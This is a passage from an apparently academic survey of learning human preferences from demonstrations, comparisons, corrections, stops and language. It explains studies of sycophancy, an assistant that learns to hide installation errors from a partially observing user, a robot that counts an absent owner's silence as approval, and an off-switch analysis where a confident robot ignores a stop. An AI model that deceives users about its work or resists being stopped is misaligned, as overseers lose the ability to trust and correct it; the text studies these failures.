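Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO with seven texts from each of 20 authors, and had GPT-4 judge which method's output sounded most like the author. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons on average, about 12 points more than supervised fine-tuning. They also asked 16 people to supply four example emails each and then choose between outputs without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 69% of the time and supervised fine-tuning won 56%.

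The theorem about cancelling pushes doesn't rule out this gain, because it applies only to a linear loss and fresh answers. DPO's loss is curved, so it pushes hardest on pairs that the model still gets wrong, and DITTO also reuses old answers. These details affect performance, and in one test the win rate fell from 70% to 57% when the researchers generated all the machine-written answers at the start.

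DITTO took 15 minutes to train on seven demonstrations, while supervised fine-tuning took two minutes. Training for more than about six rounds made the results worse. The trained models also lost general abilities, and some refused to program, replying "I have no idea how to write code." DITTO stores what it learns in a removable add-on, so switching it off for other tasks restored the lost abilities.

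To compare the two kinds of data directly, one of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and also judged 500 pairs of answers from the original model. Training on the 500 pairs worked far less well than DITTO did with the four demonstrations, because neither answer in a pair resembled what this person would write. Even with answers from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, 500 comparisons did worse than DITTO. One person's data can't establish how many comparisons equal a demonstration, but the result illustrates that a judge can only steer a model towards something that at least one of the options resembles, a limit Ibarz and colleagues also met in the exploration games.

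Labelling a person's text as better than the model's own answer is less wasteful than labelling demonstrations as better than random behaviour, as Metz and colleagues did. The model's answers are competent, so they differ from the person's text in ways that are more likely to matter. But every difference counts as an improvement, including the person's typing errors and hurried sentences. The label also becomes less reliable as the model improves. In Breakout, Ibarz and colleagues found that automatically preferring the expert's clips hurt performance, because the expert didn't use the game's best strategy, sending the ball behind the wall of bricks.

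### The limits of writers

A demonstration can't show anything the demonstrator is unable to do. The Enduro expert played so poorly compared with the trained programs that adding the expert's demonstrations made the results worse.

Writers also save effort. In the email study, Shaikh and colleagues gave people a draft by GPT-4 that they could edit or ignore. The average edit distance between the draft and the finished email was 0.43, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a completely different text). So many of the "demonstrations" contained a substantial amount of machine-written text that the person had left unchanged. Someone may leave a sentence alone because they like it, or because it isn't worth the trouble of changing. A learner that treats the finished email as a choice from all possible emails will overestimate how much the person wanted the stock phrases they left in. The person's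 actual options were closer to the draft plus whatever changes they had time to make.

When someone else wrote the prompt, paid writers and paid judges also have to guess what that person wanted. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors wrote most of the prompts for their demonstrations themselves, but most of the prompts for their comparisons came from OpenAI's customers. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Their demonstrations presumably contained similar differences of opinion, but nobody would notice them when a prompt had only one written answer.

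### What judges reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 comparisons from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points.

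In a second test, people who stated one of 266 misconceptions received either a correction or a persuasive answer that agreed with them. Crowdworkers without internet access usually preferred an explained correction to the persuasive falsehood, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the falsehood above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions the falsehood scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers had picked each falsehood as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so the test was more severe than ordinary use.

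The contrast between bare and explained corrections also shows why a preference for length is hard to measure. Both corrections are true, but the explained one is longer, more convincing and more useful. A learner given only the judge's choices can't distinguish a preference for the explanation from a preference for the extra words.

The most recent measurement, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separates warranted agreement from flattery. They used a language model to score how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim warranted agreement. On a sample of 299 answers, the model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched the human majority's 92% of the time.

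| Dataset | Judges | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% |

In the remaining pairs, both answers agreed equally. The overall preference for agreement was therefore weak, and it was often strongest where the user was right. When the user made a wrong moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. This weakens the claim that people in general teach chatbots to flatter. The datasets differ in their prompts, answers and judges, so the figures don't show which of these causes the difference.

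A chatbot could learn flattery even from judges who reward agreement only when the user is right. If most users in a dataset are right, a preference for true answers and a preference for agreeable answers predict nearly the same choices, which is close to partial identifiability. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest giving more weight to cases where the user is wrong, because those cases distinguish the two preferences.

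How judges respond to confidence depends partly on their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and suspect that this made InstructGPT hedge too much. In one example, it answered that there was no way to predict accurately what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed.

### What judges can't see

A judge who compares two results may not know how the chatbot produced them. This matters more as chatbots run commands and browse the web on a user's behalf. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a judge who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses by expected reward under that belief. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, this belief is the grounding.

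Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 to the user, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. Half of all attempts fail. When the log is empty, the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, so the user estimates that an empty log is worth −0.6 on average.

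| What the assistant does | True average value | Value as the user judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 0 | 2.7 |

A standard reward model learns the right-hand column, so the assistant learns to hide errors. If the user were 90% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure, hiding would seem worth only 0.3 to them, and the assistant would learn to show its errors.

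Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If an assistant's successes normally leave no trace and the user takes silence to mean that it did nothing, the assistant will print long logs the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the first problem deceptive inflation. They prove that when the same events always look the same to the judge, standard training either finds a truly optimal policy or produces at least one of these two faults. The result also covers DPO. Their evidence comes from proofs and small simulations, without human judges.

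Some of this loss occurs because the standard method wrongly assumes that the judge sees everything. In four simulated tests where the standard method failed, a learner that knew the judge's beliefs found the best policy in three. It failed in the fourth because the comparisons didn't contain the information it needed.

The installation example shows how that can happen. A successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If the user considers both equally likely, their choices reveal only the average value of the two, which is 6. A reward of 20 for success with errors suppressed and −8 for success without would fit every comparison just as well, and an assistant trained on it would suppress errors on purpose. The learner already has the right model of the user, so improving that model can't help. It needs evidence from someone who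 can see the difference. Lang and colleagues suggest supplementing the many cheap evaluations by people who see only part of what the assistant did with some costly ones by people who see all of it.

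## Corrections, edits and emergency stops

People can also teach a machine while it is working, by stepping in when they dislike what it is about to do. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, had a robot arm carry a cup over a laptop and asked people to push the arm away. Most robots treat such a push as a disturbance. They yield like a spring and return to their planned path once the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing until the cup is past the laptop. Bajcsy and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong reward function.

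### From a push to a change in the weights

A push acts on one point of the path, so the robot first has to guess the whole path the person wanted. It moves that point in the direction of the force, moves the neighbouring points by smaller amounts and leaves the start and the goal in place. It then compares the two paths and updates its weights:

new weights = old weights + α × [Φ(pushed path) − Φ(planned path)]

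Φ is the total of each feature along a path, and α sets how strongly the robot reacts. Suppose the planned path has five points between start and goal, and the person pushes the middle one 12 cm away from the laptop. If the shift tapers off evenly, the two points on each side move 8 and 4 cm, and the total distance from the laptop grows by 36 cm, or 0.36 m. With α = 0.5, the weight on that distance rises by 0.18. The robot then replans with the new weights, so it would also avoid a second laptop further along.

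Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, corrected the arm in three tasks: keeping the cup upright, carrying it lower and avoiding the laptop. They used less force, spent less time pushing and got closer to the desired path with the learning robot than with the one that sprang back (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, they gave the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and the other 1.7, but they didn't find the learning robot more predictable. Bajcsy and colleagues had shown everyone the desired path beforehand, and each task had only one unknown weight. The study therefore shows that a robot can use pushes, but not how well pushes reveal people's own preferences.

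### "Better than this" is not "best"

A correction starts from whatever the machine was doing, and making one takes effort. People may stop correcting once the result is good enough, even if it is still far from what they would like most.

Suppose the robot plans to pass directly over the laptop and the owner pushes the robot 10 cm to the side. The robot assigns equal probability to the owner wanting the laptop as safe as possible and to the owner wanting only a small detour.

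| Distance from the laptop | Value if the owner wants safety | Value if the owner wants a small detour | Effort of pushing that far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 cm | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 30 cm | 3 | −1 | 4.5 |

A robot that reads the push as a demonstration assumes the owner picked 10 cm as the best of the four distances. With β = 1, an owner who wants safety would do that 9% of the time, and one who wants a small detour would do it 53% of the time. The robot's probability that the owner wants safety falls from 50% to 14%, and it learns to pass close to the laptop. But once we subtract the effort of pushing, 10 cm is the best push for both kinds of owner. A robot that accounts for effort ends up at 42%. A robot that concludes only that 10 cm is better than 0 cm stays at 50%, because both kinds of owner prefer 10 cm to 0 cm.

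The next day the robot passes at 10 cm and the owner pushes it out to 20 cm. The robot that treats pushes as comparisons now assigns a 73% probability to the owner wanting safety, while the one that treats them as demonstrations assigns only 16%.

Which mistake the robot makes depends on the choice set. Jeon and colleagues let the person choose among all possible pushes, which gives the misleading 14% here unless the designer adds a penalty for effort. In *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, Larian, Belsare and colleagues limit the choices to the original and corrected trajectories. That is safer, but it discards the weak evidence from the owner's not pushing further.

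### When nobody intervenes

Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, criticises methods that treat every intervention as a demonstration or a fixed penalty. In the model Bıyık describes, a person compares what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and intervenes when the difference is worth the trouble. In simplified form:

P(intervene) = F(expected gain − cost of intervening)

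F is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve. It is S-shaped and equals 50% when the gain equals the cost. The gain depends on what the person expects, so an owner may grab a robot that was about to swerve on its own.

Under the model, not intervening is also evidence. Bıyık treats it as implicit approval, provided the person is present and able to intervene. Suppose the robot crosses the rug and nobody pushes it. A push carries a penalty of 1, and its benefit is 2 for an owner who minds about the rug and 0 for one who doesn't. The robot starts with a 50% probability that the owner minds.

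| Situation | Silence if the owner minds | Silence if the owner doesn't | Belief that the owner minds, after one crossing | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner always watches | 16% | 84% | 16% | Almost 0% |
| The owner watches half the time | 58% | 92% | 39% | 1% |
| The owner watches, but expects a push to achieve little (a gain of 0.5) | 69% | 84% | 45% | 12% |
| The owner is out | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

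A robot that wrongly assumes the top row applies will treat inattention and resignation as approval. Bıyık's proviso excludes cases where the owner is absent, but not those where the owner has given up. The robot can also cause that resignation, since an owner whose pushes never had a lasting effect has good reason to stop pushing. A robot that makes this assumption could rig the learning process, in Armstrong and colleagues' terms, by crossing the rug when nobody is looking and counting the lack of a push as approval.

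### Pushes the robot has no concept for

A push usually changes more than the person intended. Someone who presses a robot arm down to lower a cup may also tilt the cup, and a robot that updates the weight on every feature of its reward then learns about tilt too. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, tried updating only the weight on the feature that changed most. Twelve people corrected an arm using both versions. When both the height and the tilt were wrong at the start, the one-feature robot learned a better reward. When only the height was wrong, it was better at leaving the tilt alone but learned the height less well. In both cases it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people reported less need to undo things it had wrongly learned. The time and force people used did not differ significantly between the two versions.

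When a person pushes a robot to undo an earlier push, the two pushes aren't independent evidence of what the person wants. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues more generally that people often need several connected corrections to convey what they want, and that a robot loses information by learning from each one separately.

Both of Losey and colleagues' rules assume that the robot's list of features includes what the person cares about. Suppose the robot's only feature is height, and someone pushes the arm sideways to keep hot coffee away from their body. The arm also drops a little, so the robot concludes that the person wants the cup lower. Keeping a probability for every hypothesis doesn't prevent this, because Bayesian updating only compares the hypotheses with each other. If one hypothesis gives the push a probability of 0.002 and the only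 other one gives it 0.0001, the robot becomes 95% sure of the first, although both explain the push badly.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use the poor fit as a warning. Their robot estimates β afresh for each push by asking how much of the force was wasted:

β = k / (2λ × [|u|² − |u*|²])

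Here u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the penalty on effort. Take k = 2 and λ = 1. If the person pushes down with a force of 1 and sideways with 0.2, the squared force is 1.04. A push of 1 straight down would have lowered the arm by the same amount with a squared force of 1, so the difference is 0.04 and β is 25. If they push down with 1 and sideways with 3, which nobody who cared only about height would do, the difference is 9 and β is 0.11.

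The robot then scales its update by the probability that one of its features explains the push. Bobu and colleagues calibrated this probability on pushes from 12 people whose intentions they knew, then tested the method with 12 participants. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, it had significantly lower regret than a robot with a fixed β (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two robots did equally well. Participants also noticed the robot learning fewer false lessons, although they didn't rate it as better at completing the task.

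The warning can miss real problems and raise false alarms. In a related test, 12 people guided the arm to keep a cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from a person's body. Some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop, which it did have a feature for, and from one of these it confidently inferred that the laptop mattered. In another test, people sensibly lowered the cup gradually, but the robot's formula for "close to the table" favoured bringing it down at once, so the method treated their demonstrations as confused. Bobu and colleagues also say that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

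A low β shows that the robot has misunderstood, but it doesn't show what the person meant. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask for clarification or ignore the push. Ignoring it keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but the robot then carries on doing what the person objected to.

### Learning without a list of features

Another answer is to drop the list. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train a neural network that gives each situation a reward directly. They turn all three kinds of feedback into comparisons and add up the losses:

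total loss = loss(demonstrations) + loss(corrections) + loss(preferences)

For a demonstration, a program makes slightly bent copies of the demonstrated path and labels each copy as worse than the demonstration. This is more informative than Metz and colleagues' comparison with random behaviour, because the copies are close to the demonstrated path. For a correction, the network has to rank the stretch produced by the person's push above both the robot's original stretch and bent copies of the pushed one. For preferences, the network only has to reproduce the person's ranking.

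Comparing a correction with bent copies of it repeats the mistake from the laptop example. Suppose the owner pushes the arm to 10 cm and the program generates a copy at 12 cm. The program labels the copy as worse, although an owner who wants safety would prefer it. Mehta and Losey assume that a correction shows the right way to do that part of the task, rather than just an improvement on what the robot was doing.

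In a test with 15 simulated people who each gave six pieces of feedback, two pieces of each of the three kinds led to less regret than six pieces of only one or two kinds. Corrections alone beat demonstrations alone, apparently because the person gave all the demonstrations at the start, while each correction responded to the robot's latest attempt. The learner that combined all three kinds did about as well as a Bayesian learner that knew all the relevant features (p = 0.55).

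A second simulation, which used one demonstration followed by 19 corrections, varied how many of the relevant features the robot had. When it had all of them, feature-based methods did as well as the network or better. When one was missing, the network did better in most comparisons, and when all were missing, it did better in every task.

Mehta and Losey then had 15 people teach a real robot arm, five for each of three tasks. Each person used four learning methods and gave six pieces of feedback to each. The combined method had less regret than two of its three rivals in every task, and less than all three in the task where the arm had to keep away from the person. But only the combined method received all three kinds of feedback, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from the mixture and how much from the algorithm. Corrections are useful only once the machine is roughly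 right. With two of the rival methods, people could correct part of the movement after two demonstrations, but the robot was still so far off that they demonstrated the whole task again.

Dropping the list of features also makes a wrong reward harder to detect. A robot with three features can detect when none of them explains a push, but a flexible network can nearly always find some reward that does. Bobu and colleagues expect that exposing a wrong one would take many varied examples.

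### What a stop leaves open

An emergency stop takes less effort than a push and gives less information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the off-switch game, a simplified assistance game, to study when a robot should accept being stopped. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that crossing the rug is worth 3 to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −4, while being off is worth 0. Crossing at once is worth 0.2 on average. Waiting for the owner to decide is worth 1.8 on average if the owner always decides correctly, because the owner allows the good crossing and stops the bad one. If the owner decides wrongly 20% of the time, waiting is still worth 1.12. The robot has a reason to leave the off switch alone because the owner knows something the robot doesn't.

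That reason disappears as the robot becomes more certain. If it is 95% sure that crossing is worth 3, crossing at once is worth 2.65 and waiting for the same fallible owner is worth 2.24, so by its own estimate the robot does better to ignore the switch. Ignoring it is fine if the 95% is justified. But a robot can also become that sure by taking an absent owner's silence for approval, or by attributing pushes to the wrong feature, and then it will resist a stop when it most needs one.

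If the owner does press the switch, the robot that was 60% sure becomes only 27% sure, but it still doesn't know whether the owner would rather have the mug brought round the rug, left in the hall or handed over in person. That is why stops narrowed the possible rewards least in Larian and colleagues' comparison, even though they helped Baur and colleagues' learner find areas to avoid. A robot that responds only by staying off avoids that mistake but doesn't deliver the mug.

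### Editing a draft

Someone who edits a chatbot's draft is also correcting a machine. The edit depends on what the chatbot wrote and takes effort, and the result is better than the draft but may not be what the person would have written themselves. Leaving a sentence unchanged is similar to letting a machine continue without correcting it.

With text, the effort a change takes has little to do with how much it matters. Suppose a draft email has a stiff greeting and presents its argument in the wrong order. Fixing the greeting has a benefit of 1 to the user and takes an effort of 0.2 on the same scale. Fixing the order has a benefit of 3 but takes an effort of 4, because the user has to rewrite most of the email.

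| Flaw | Value of fixing it | Chance that the user edits it | Chance that the user prefers a draft without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff greeting | 1 | 79% | 73% |
| Wrong order | 3 | 16% | 95% |

The edit column uses Bıyık's formula, and the last column uses the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 for a choice between two finished drafts that differ only in that flaw. A learner that ignores effort would infer from the edits that greetings matter more than the order of the argument. It would correctly infer the opposite from the comparisons. More edits of the same kind wouldn't remove this bias against tedious repairs. One advantage of the edit is that it shows what the user wanted in place of the greeting.

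How the developer trains on the edit matters too. Supervised fine-tuning treats the finished email as a demonstration, so if the user changed 10 of 200 words, training also raises the probability of the 190 that the chatbot wrote. The partly edited GPT-4 drafts in Shaikh and colleagues' email study have the same problem.

The developer could instead use direct preference optimisation, with the edited email as the better answer and the draft as the worse one. The loss depends on the difference between the two texts' log-probabilities, so the contributions from words before the first change cancel exactly. Training therefore doesn't reward the opening sentences merely because the user left them alone. Unchanged words after that point don't cancel exactly, because the chatbot predicts them from different preceding text.

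Treating the edit as a comparison still doesn't reveal that the argument was in the wrong order, because the user never changed the order. To find that out, the developer could have the chatbot write a second version with the argument rearranged and ask the user which they prefer.

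## Explaining in words compared with showing

A user who thinks a draft email makes its points in the wrong order can also say so. That takes a few seconds, while rearranging the email might take ten minutes. But words work only if the listener knows what they refer to. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) tested how much this matters.

They paired people online for a game in which the learner had eight seconds per round to steer a robot character and collect coloured shapes. The learner saw the shapes and colours but not the points each object was worth, which ranged from −10 to 10. The teacher saw the points. After each round, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. Some teachers also saw the shapes and colours, while others saw only the points. The 164 pairs who completed ten rounds had these average scores:

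| | Teacher saw shapes and colours | Teacher saw only points |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so chatting with a teacher who couldn't see the shapes and colours didn't raise the average score. Those teachers resorted to remarks such as "top left corner is the best", which didn't help in the next round because the objects had moved. Demonstrators didn't have this problem. Most of them played for the highest score and left the learner to work out why they made their choices.

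Learners also picked up different things from the two methods. If a teacher collects a pink circle, the learner can't tell whether it is good because it is pink, because it is round, or both. Learners who watched demonstrations picked up the general value of circles, but only those who chatted with a fully sighted teacher gave pink circles the right extra weight. But many of those teachers named the best objects immediately and said late or not at all that triangles were worthless.

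A robot and its owner can easily be like the mismatched pairs. The instruction "Keep off the antique rug" doesn't help a robot that can't tell an antique rug from a new one, but the robot could still copy a demonstrated route around the rug.

### When words do better

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) varied how complicated the lesson was in *Show or tell?* to find out when language has the advantage. Their first experiment had 208 pairs of participants and used eight kinds of object, which differed in colour, shape and whether they were filled. Each kind was worth +1 or −1. The simplest rules depended on one feature, such as blue objects being good. A harder rule was that filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes were good. At the end, the learner gave the value of each kind.

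Language led to more correct answers than demonstration, and the difference grew as the rules became more complex. The regression coefficients imply that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstration for the simplest rules, and about 3.6 times as high for the most complex. There was weaker evidence (p = 0.045) that people who learned from demonstrations settled on rules that were too simple. For example, they might conclude that all triangles are good because the teacher collected mostly triangles.

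A second experiment, with 284 pairs, hid the features from some of the teachers. This had little effect on demonstrations, but it cut the odds of a correct answer after verbal teaching by a factor of about four relative to demonstrations. With the harder rules, demonstrators found the game easy while their learners found it hard, whereas teachers and learners who used words agreed about the difficulty. Demonstrating takes the teacher less effort partly because the learner has to infer the rule.

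Language's advantage over demonstrations might come from the vocabulary people already share. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, removed that shared vocabulary by training pairs of neural networks that had to invent their own signals. Demonstrations worked better on new cases when there were three colours and three shapes, but the invented language worked better when there were more of each. This may be because the number of possible demonstrations grows much faster than the number of facts like "red is good". The networks could send ten symbols or two demonstrations, and the exact point at which language overtakes demonstrations depends on those limits.

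Demonstrations can communicate too. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) found that people systematically change what they do when they are teaching. But in the second of the 2023 experiments, 75% of demonstrations just earned the maximum score, so a learner that assumed every move was meant to teach something would usually have been wrong.

In both *Show or tell?* papers, the teachers read the values off a screen. The experiments therefore measure how well a known rule passes from one person to another, and they can't show how well people put their own values into words.

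### What to do here, or what is good in general

Someone who does use words still has to decide what to say. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, distinguish instructions, which name an action, from descriptions, which give information about the reward function. Which is more useful depends on the horizon, H, the number of situations the listener will face before hearing from the speaker again. The value of an utterance is

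U = (1/H) × reward in the present situation + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in later situations

Their example is a guide who advises tourists picking mushrooms. Suppose green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2, while spots add 1, a plain cap adds 0 and stripes subtract 1. There are nine kinds of mushroom, and each patch contains three of them. The first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a plain red one (0) and a spotted blue one (−1). The tourist knows only what the guide says, and picks at random when that isn't enough to choose a mushroom.

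| What the guide says | Reward in this patch | Average in later patches | U for 1 patch | U for 2 patches | U for 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick the spotted red one" | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| "Green is worth 2" | 0 | 1.29 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

The instruction does badly in later patches because only a third of them contain a spotted red mushroom. In the others the tourist picks at random, which loses 0.125 on average. Green mushrooms appear in 64 of the 84 possible patches and are worth 2 on average, so the advice about green is the most useful in the long run, even though the tourist's current patch has no green mushrooms.

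Ninety-nine people played the guide and produced 2,772 utterances, and all but three of the people used both instructions and descriptions. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for tourists who would visit two or four. A guide who gives an instruction is therefore probably thinking only of the current patch, so the listener shouldn't generalise much from it. One simulated listener inferred both the rewards and how many patches the guide had in mind. It averaged 0.94 per later patch from people's utterances, compared with 0.79 for a listener that took them literally. The best possible average is 1.75.

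The listener that inferred the horizon did slightly better than one that knew it, because people didn't choose their words exactly as the model predicted. People were also more honest than the model predicted. A guide who cares only about the tourist's basket should say that spots are worth 2 if the exaggeration leads to better picks, but people regularly gave the true value of 1.

### A remark instead of a choice

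Robots can learn from remarks about their attempts at a task, as well as from instructions and descriptions. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares such remarks with choices between attempts. A robot arm had to pick up a spoon that hung above a pan on a stove. In one condition, people watched one attempt and typed a remark such as "move farther from the stove". In the other, they watched two attempts and picked the better one. Ten people did 20 rounds of each.

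In a survey afterwards, the ten participants rated the language method 23.9% higher on average than comparisons. They took 11.3% less time per answer with language, including typing, apparently because watching a second attempt and deciding between two similar ones took longer than writing a sentence. Their ratings of the movement the robot selected as best also improved faster with language (p < 0.05). Eight of the ten still called comparisons convenient, while six said the same of language. The sample is small, and the researchers had first trained the system on sentences about only the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and its success with the spoon.

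The method turns every remark into two kinds of comparison. "Move farther from the stove" becomes a preference for an imagined attempt farther from the stove over the one the person saw, and also over the attempts that other remarks would have produced, such as a faster one. Bıyık explains that someone who comments on the size of the slices and not on the amount of syrup has revealed which of the two they care about. In simulations, the robot learned better with both kinds of comparison than with either alone. But the topic of a remark is weaker evidence if people mention whatever is easiest to put into words.

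### Letting a language model ask

The robots in these experiments waited for the person to speak. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 interviewed people for up to five minutes and then predicted their decisions. It asked them to judge invented borderline cases, answer yes-or-no questions or answer open questions. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, for article recommendations, labelled existing examples. The 388 participants gave their views on which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept.

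The interviews led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven when speed counted too. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs in all three subject areas. Some of these advantages were statistically significant for articles and email addresses, but none were for stealing bread. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so.

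Later systems combine several kinds of question. *GUIDE* (2026) picks the question with the highest expected information gain, and also uses free statements to update the same belief about the user. If an investor says "I love volatility", a language model scores what this implies about their tolerance for risk. The score is only a quasi-likelihood, because it comes from the model's judgement and not from data on how often cautious and bold investors say such things. *When and How to Ask* (2026) reports a study of conversational recommendations in which no single way of asking suited the whole dialogue. Early on, people mostly preferred questions about general attributes to ones about particular items.

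### Is speaking just another choice?

A defender of the common formalism can reply that none of this makes language special, because cognitive scientists already model speaking as a choice among things a person could have said. In the Rational Speech Acts framework, which Sumers and colleagues adapted for the mushroom study, a literal listener knows only the dictionary meaning of each sentence. The speaker picks a sentence by the Boltzmann rule, favouring sentences that would best inform the literal listener. A pragmatic listener then works backwards from the sentence to what the speaker meant.

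Suppose a house has a rug in the hall and another in the kitchen. The owner wants to protect either the hall rug alone or both, and the robot gives each possibility 50%. "Avoid the hall rug" is true in both cases, so a literal listener who hears it stays at 50%. "Avoid both rugs" is true in only one case, so it would make that listener certain. With β = 1, an owner who wants to protect both rugs says "Avoid the hall rug" a third of the time, while an owner who wants to protect only the hall rug always says it. A pragmatic robot that hears "Avoid the hall rug" therefore becomes 75% sure that the kitchen rug doesn't matter.

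The robot has drawn a conclusion about a rug that nobody mentioned, and it may be wrong. An owner who forgot about the kitchen rug would say the same thing whether or not the conclusion was true, so the robot's belief should have stayed at 50%. The locked shortcut example has the same problem, except that a route was missing there rather than a sentence.

A speaker who gives a reason can still be modelled as making a choice, if the grounding is right. "Avoid the rug" and "Avoid the rug, because your wheels are muddy" allow the same routes today, so Jeon and colleagues' grounding, which translates sentences into trajectories, would discard the reason. Sumers and colleagues let a description rule out reward functions directly. A similar grounding could use the reason to rule out reward functions under which the robot must stay off the rug even when its wheels are clean.

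Explaining in words also lets people state exceptions that nobody asked about. One participant in a study by Li and colleagues answered a question from GPT-4 about stealing bread from a large corporation to feed a family. The participant probably wouldn't mind that, but added that stealing it to get back at the corporation would be a problem. A plain "yes" would have left out this exception. A learner can represent it if its reward function takes motives into account. *GUIDE* stores conditional preferences as separate rules because changing the weights on its existing dimensions can't express them.

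The formalism also covers a robot asking the person questions, since a robot can already choose questions by expected information gain. The same method applies to open questions, which have many more possible answers.

Statements that introduce new concepts are harder to interpret. Suppose the owner says "That rug is an heirloom" to a robot whose reward function has weights only for dirt and delay. No combination of those weights captures what the owner means, and Bayesian updating can't add a third. People in the mushroom experiment chose from menus with 25 possible utterances, all with meanings fixed in advance. Sumers and colleagues leave uncertain meanings and two-way dialogue to future work. A modern language model already has a concept of heirlooms, so it may cope well in practice. But nobody has written down its hypotheses or its likelihood, so using one gives up a main advantage of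 the formalism, which is that a designer can find a wrong assumption and replace it.

Dialogue can also change the speaker's mind. The robot might ask whether the owner would still object if it wiped its wheels first, and the owner, who had never considered this, might decide that they wouldn't. A learner with a fixed reward function has to treat the answer as evidence of a value the owner had all along. Armstrong and colleagues' maps from histories to beliefs allow other interpretations, but they don't specify which one a designer should adopt.

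Li and colleagues checked whether the interviews had influenced people. For each test question, they compared the share of "yes" answers among people GPT-4 had interviewed with the share among people who had written a paragraph, and saw no effect. This is reassuring about short, neutral interviews. But opposite changes of mind would cancel out in this comparison, and the interviewer had no goal that changing people's minds would serve.

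### Why people's words can mislead

Words can fail even when they fit the formalism, partly because they can be vague. "Be careful around that stove" might mean that the arm should move more slowly, higher or farther away, and Hirota and colleagues leave such remarks to future work. If the robot wrongly takes "careful" to mean "slow", the owner may never find out. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) criticises existing systems for giving people little insight into how a subjective description becomes measurable criteria.

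People also state principles that they don't apply. One of Li and colleagues' participants wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu", probably because they hadn't thought of universities when writing. Predictions based on the written paragraphs about email were slightly worse than predictions made without any information from the person, although this could be chance. Asking about concrete cases catches gaps in what people write, which is a good reason to combine descriptions with comparisons.

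The cake eater who says she wants avocado toast is a different case, because a concrete question might not reveal what she wants. If she says it to impress her friends, she may repeat it however often the learner asks. But if she is trying to change her diet, her words are better evidence of what she wants than her meals are, so the learner can't assume that behaviour is more reliable than speech.

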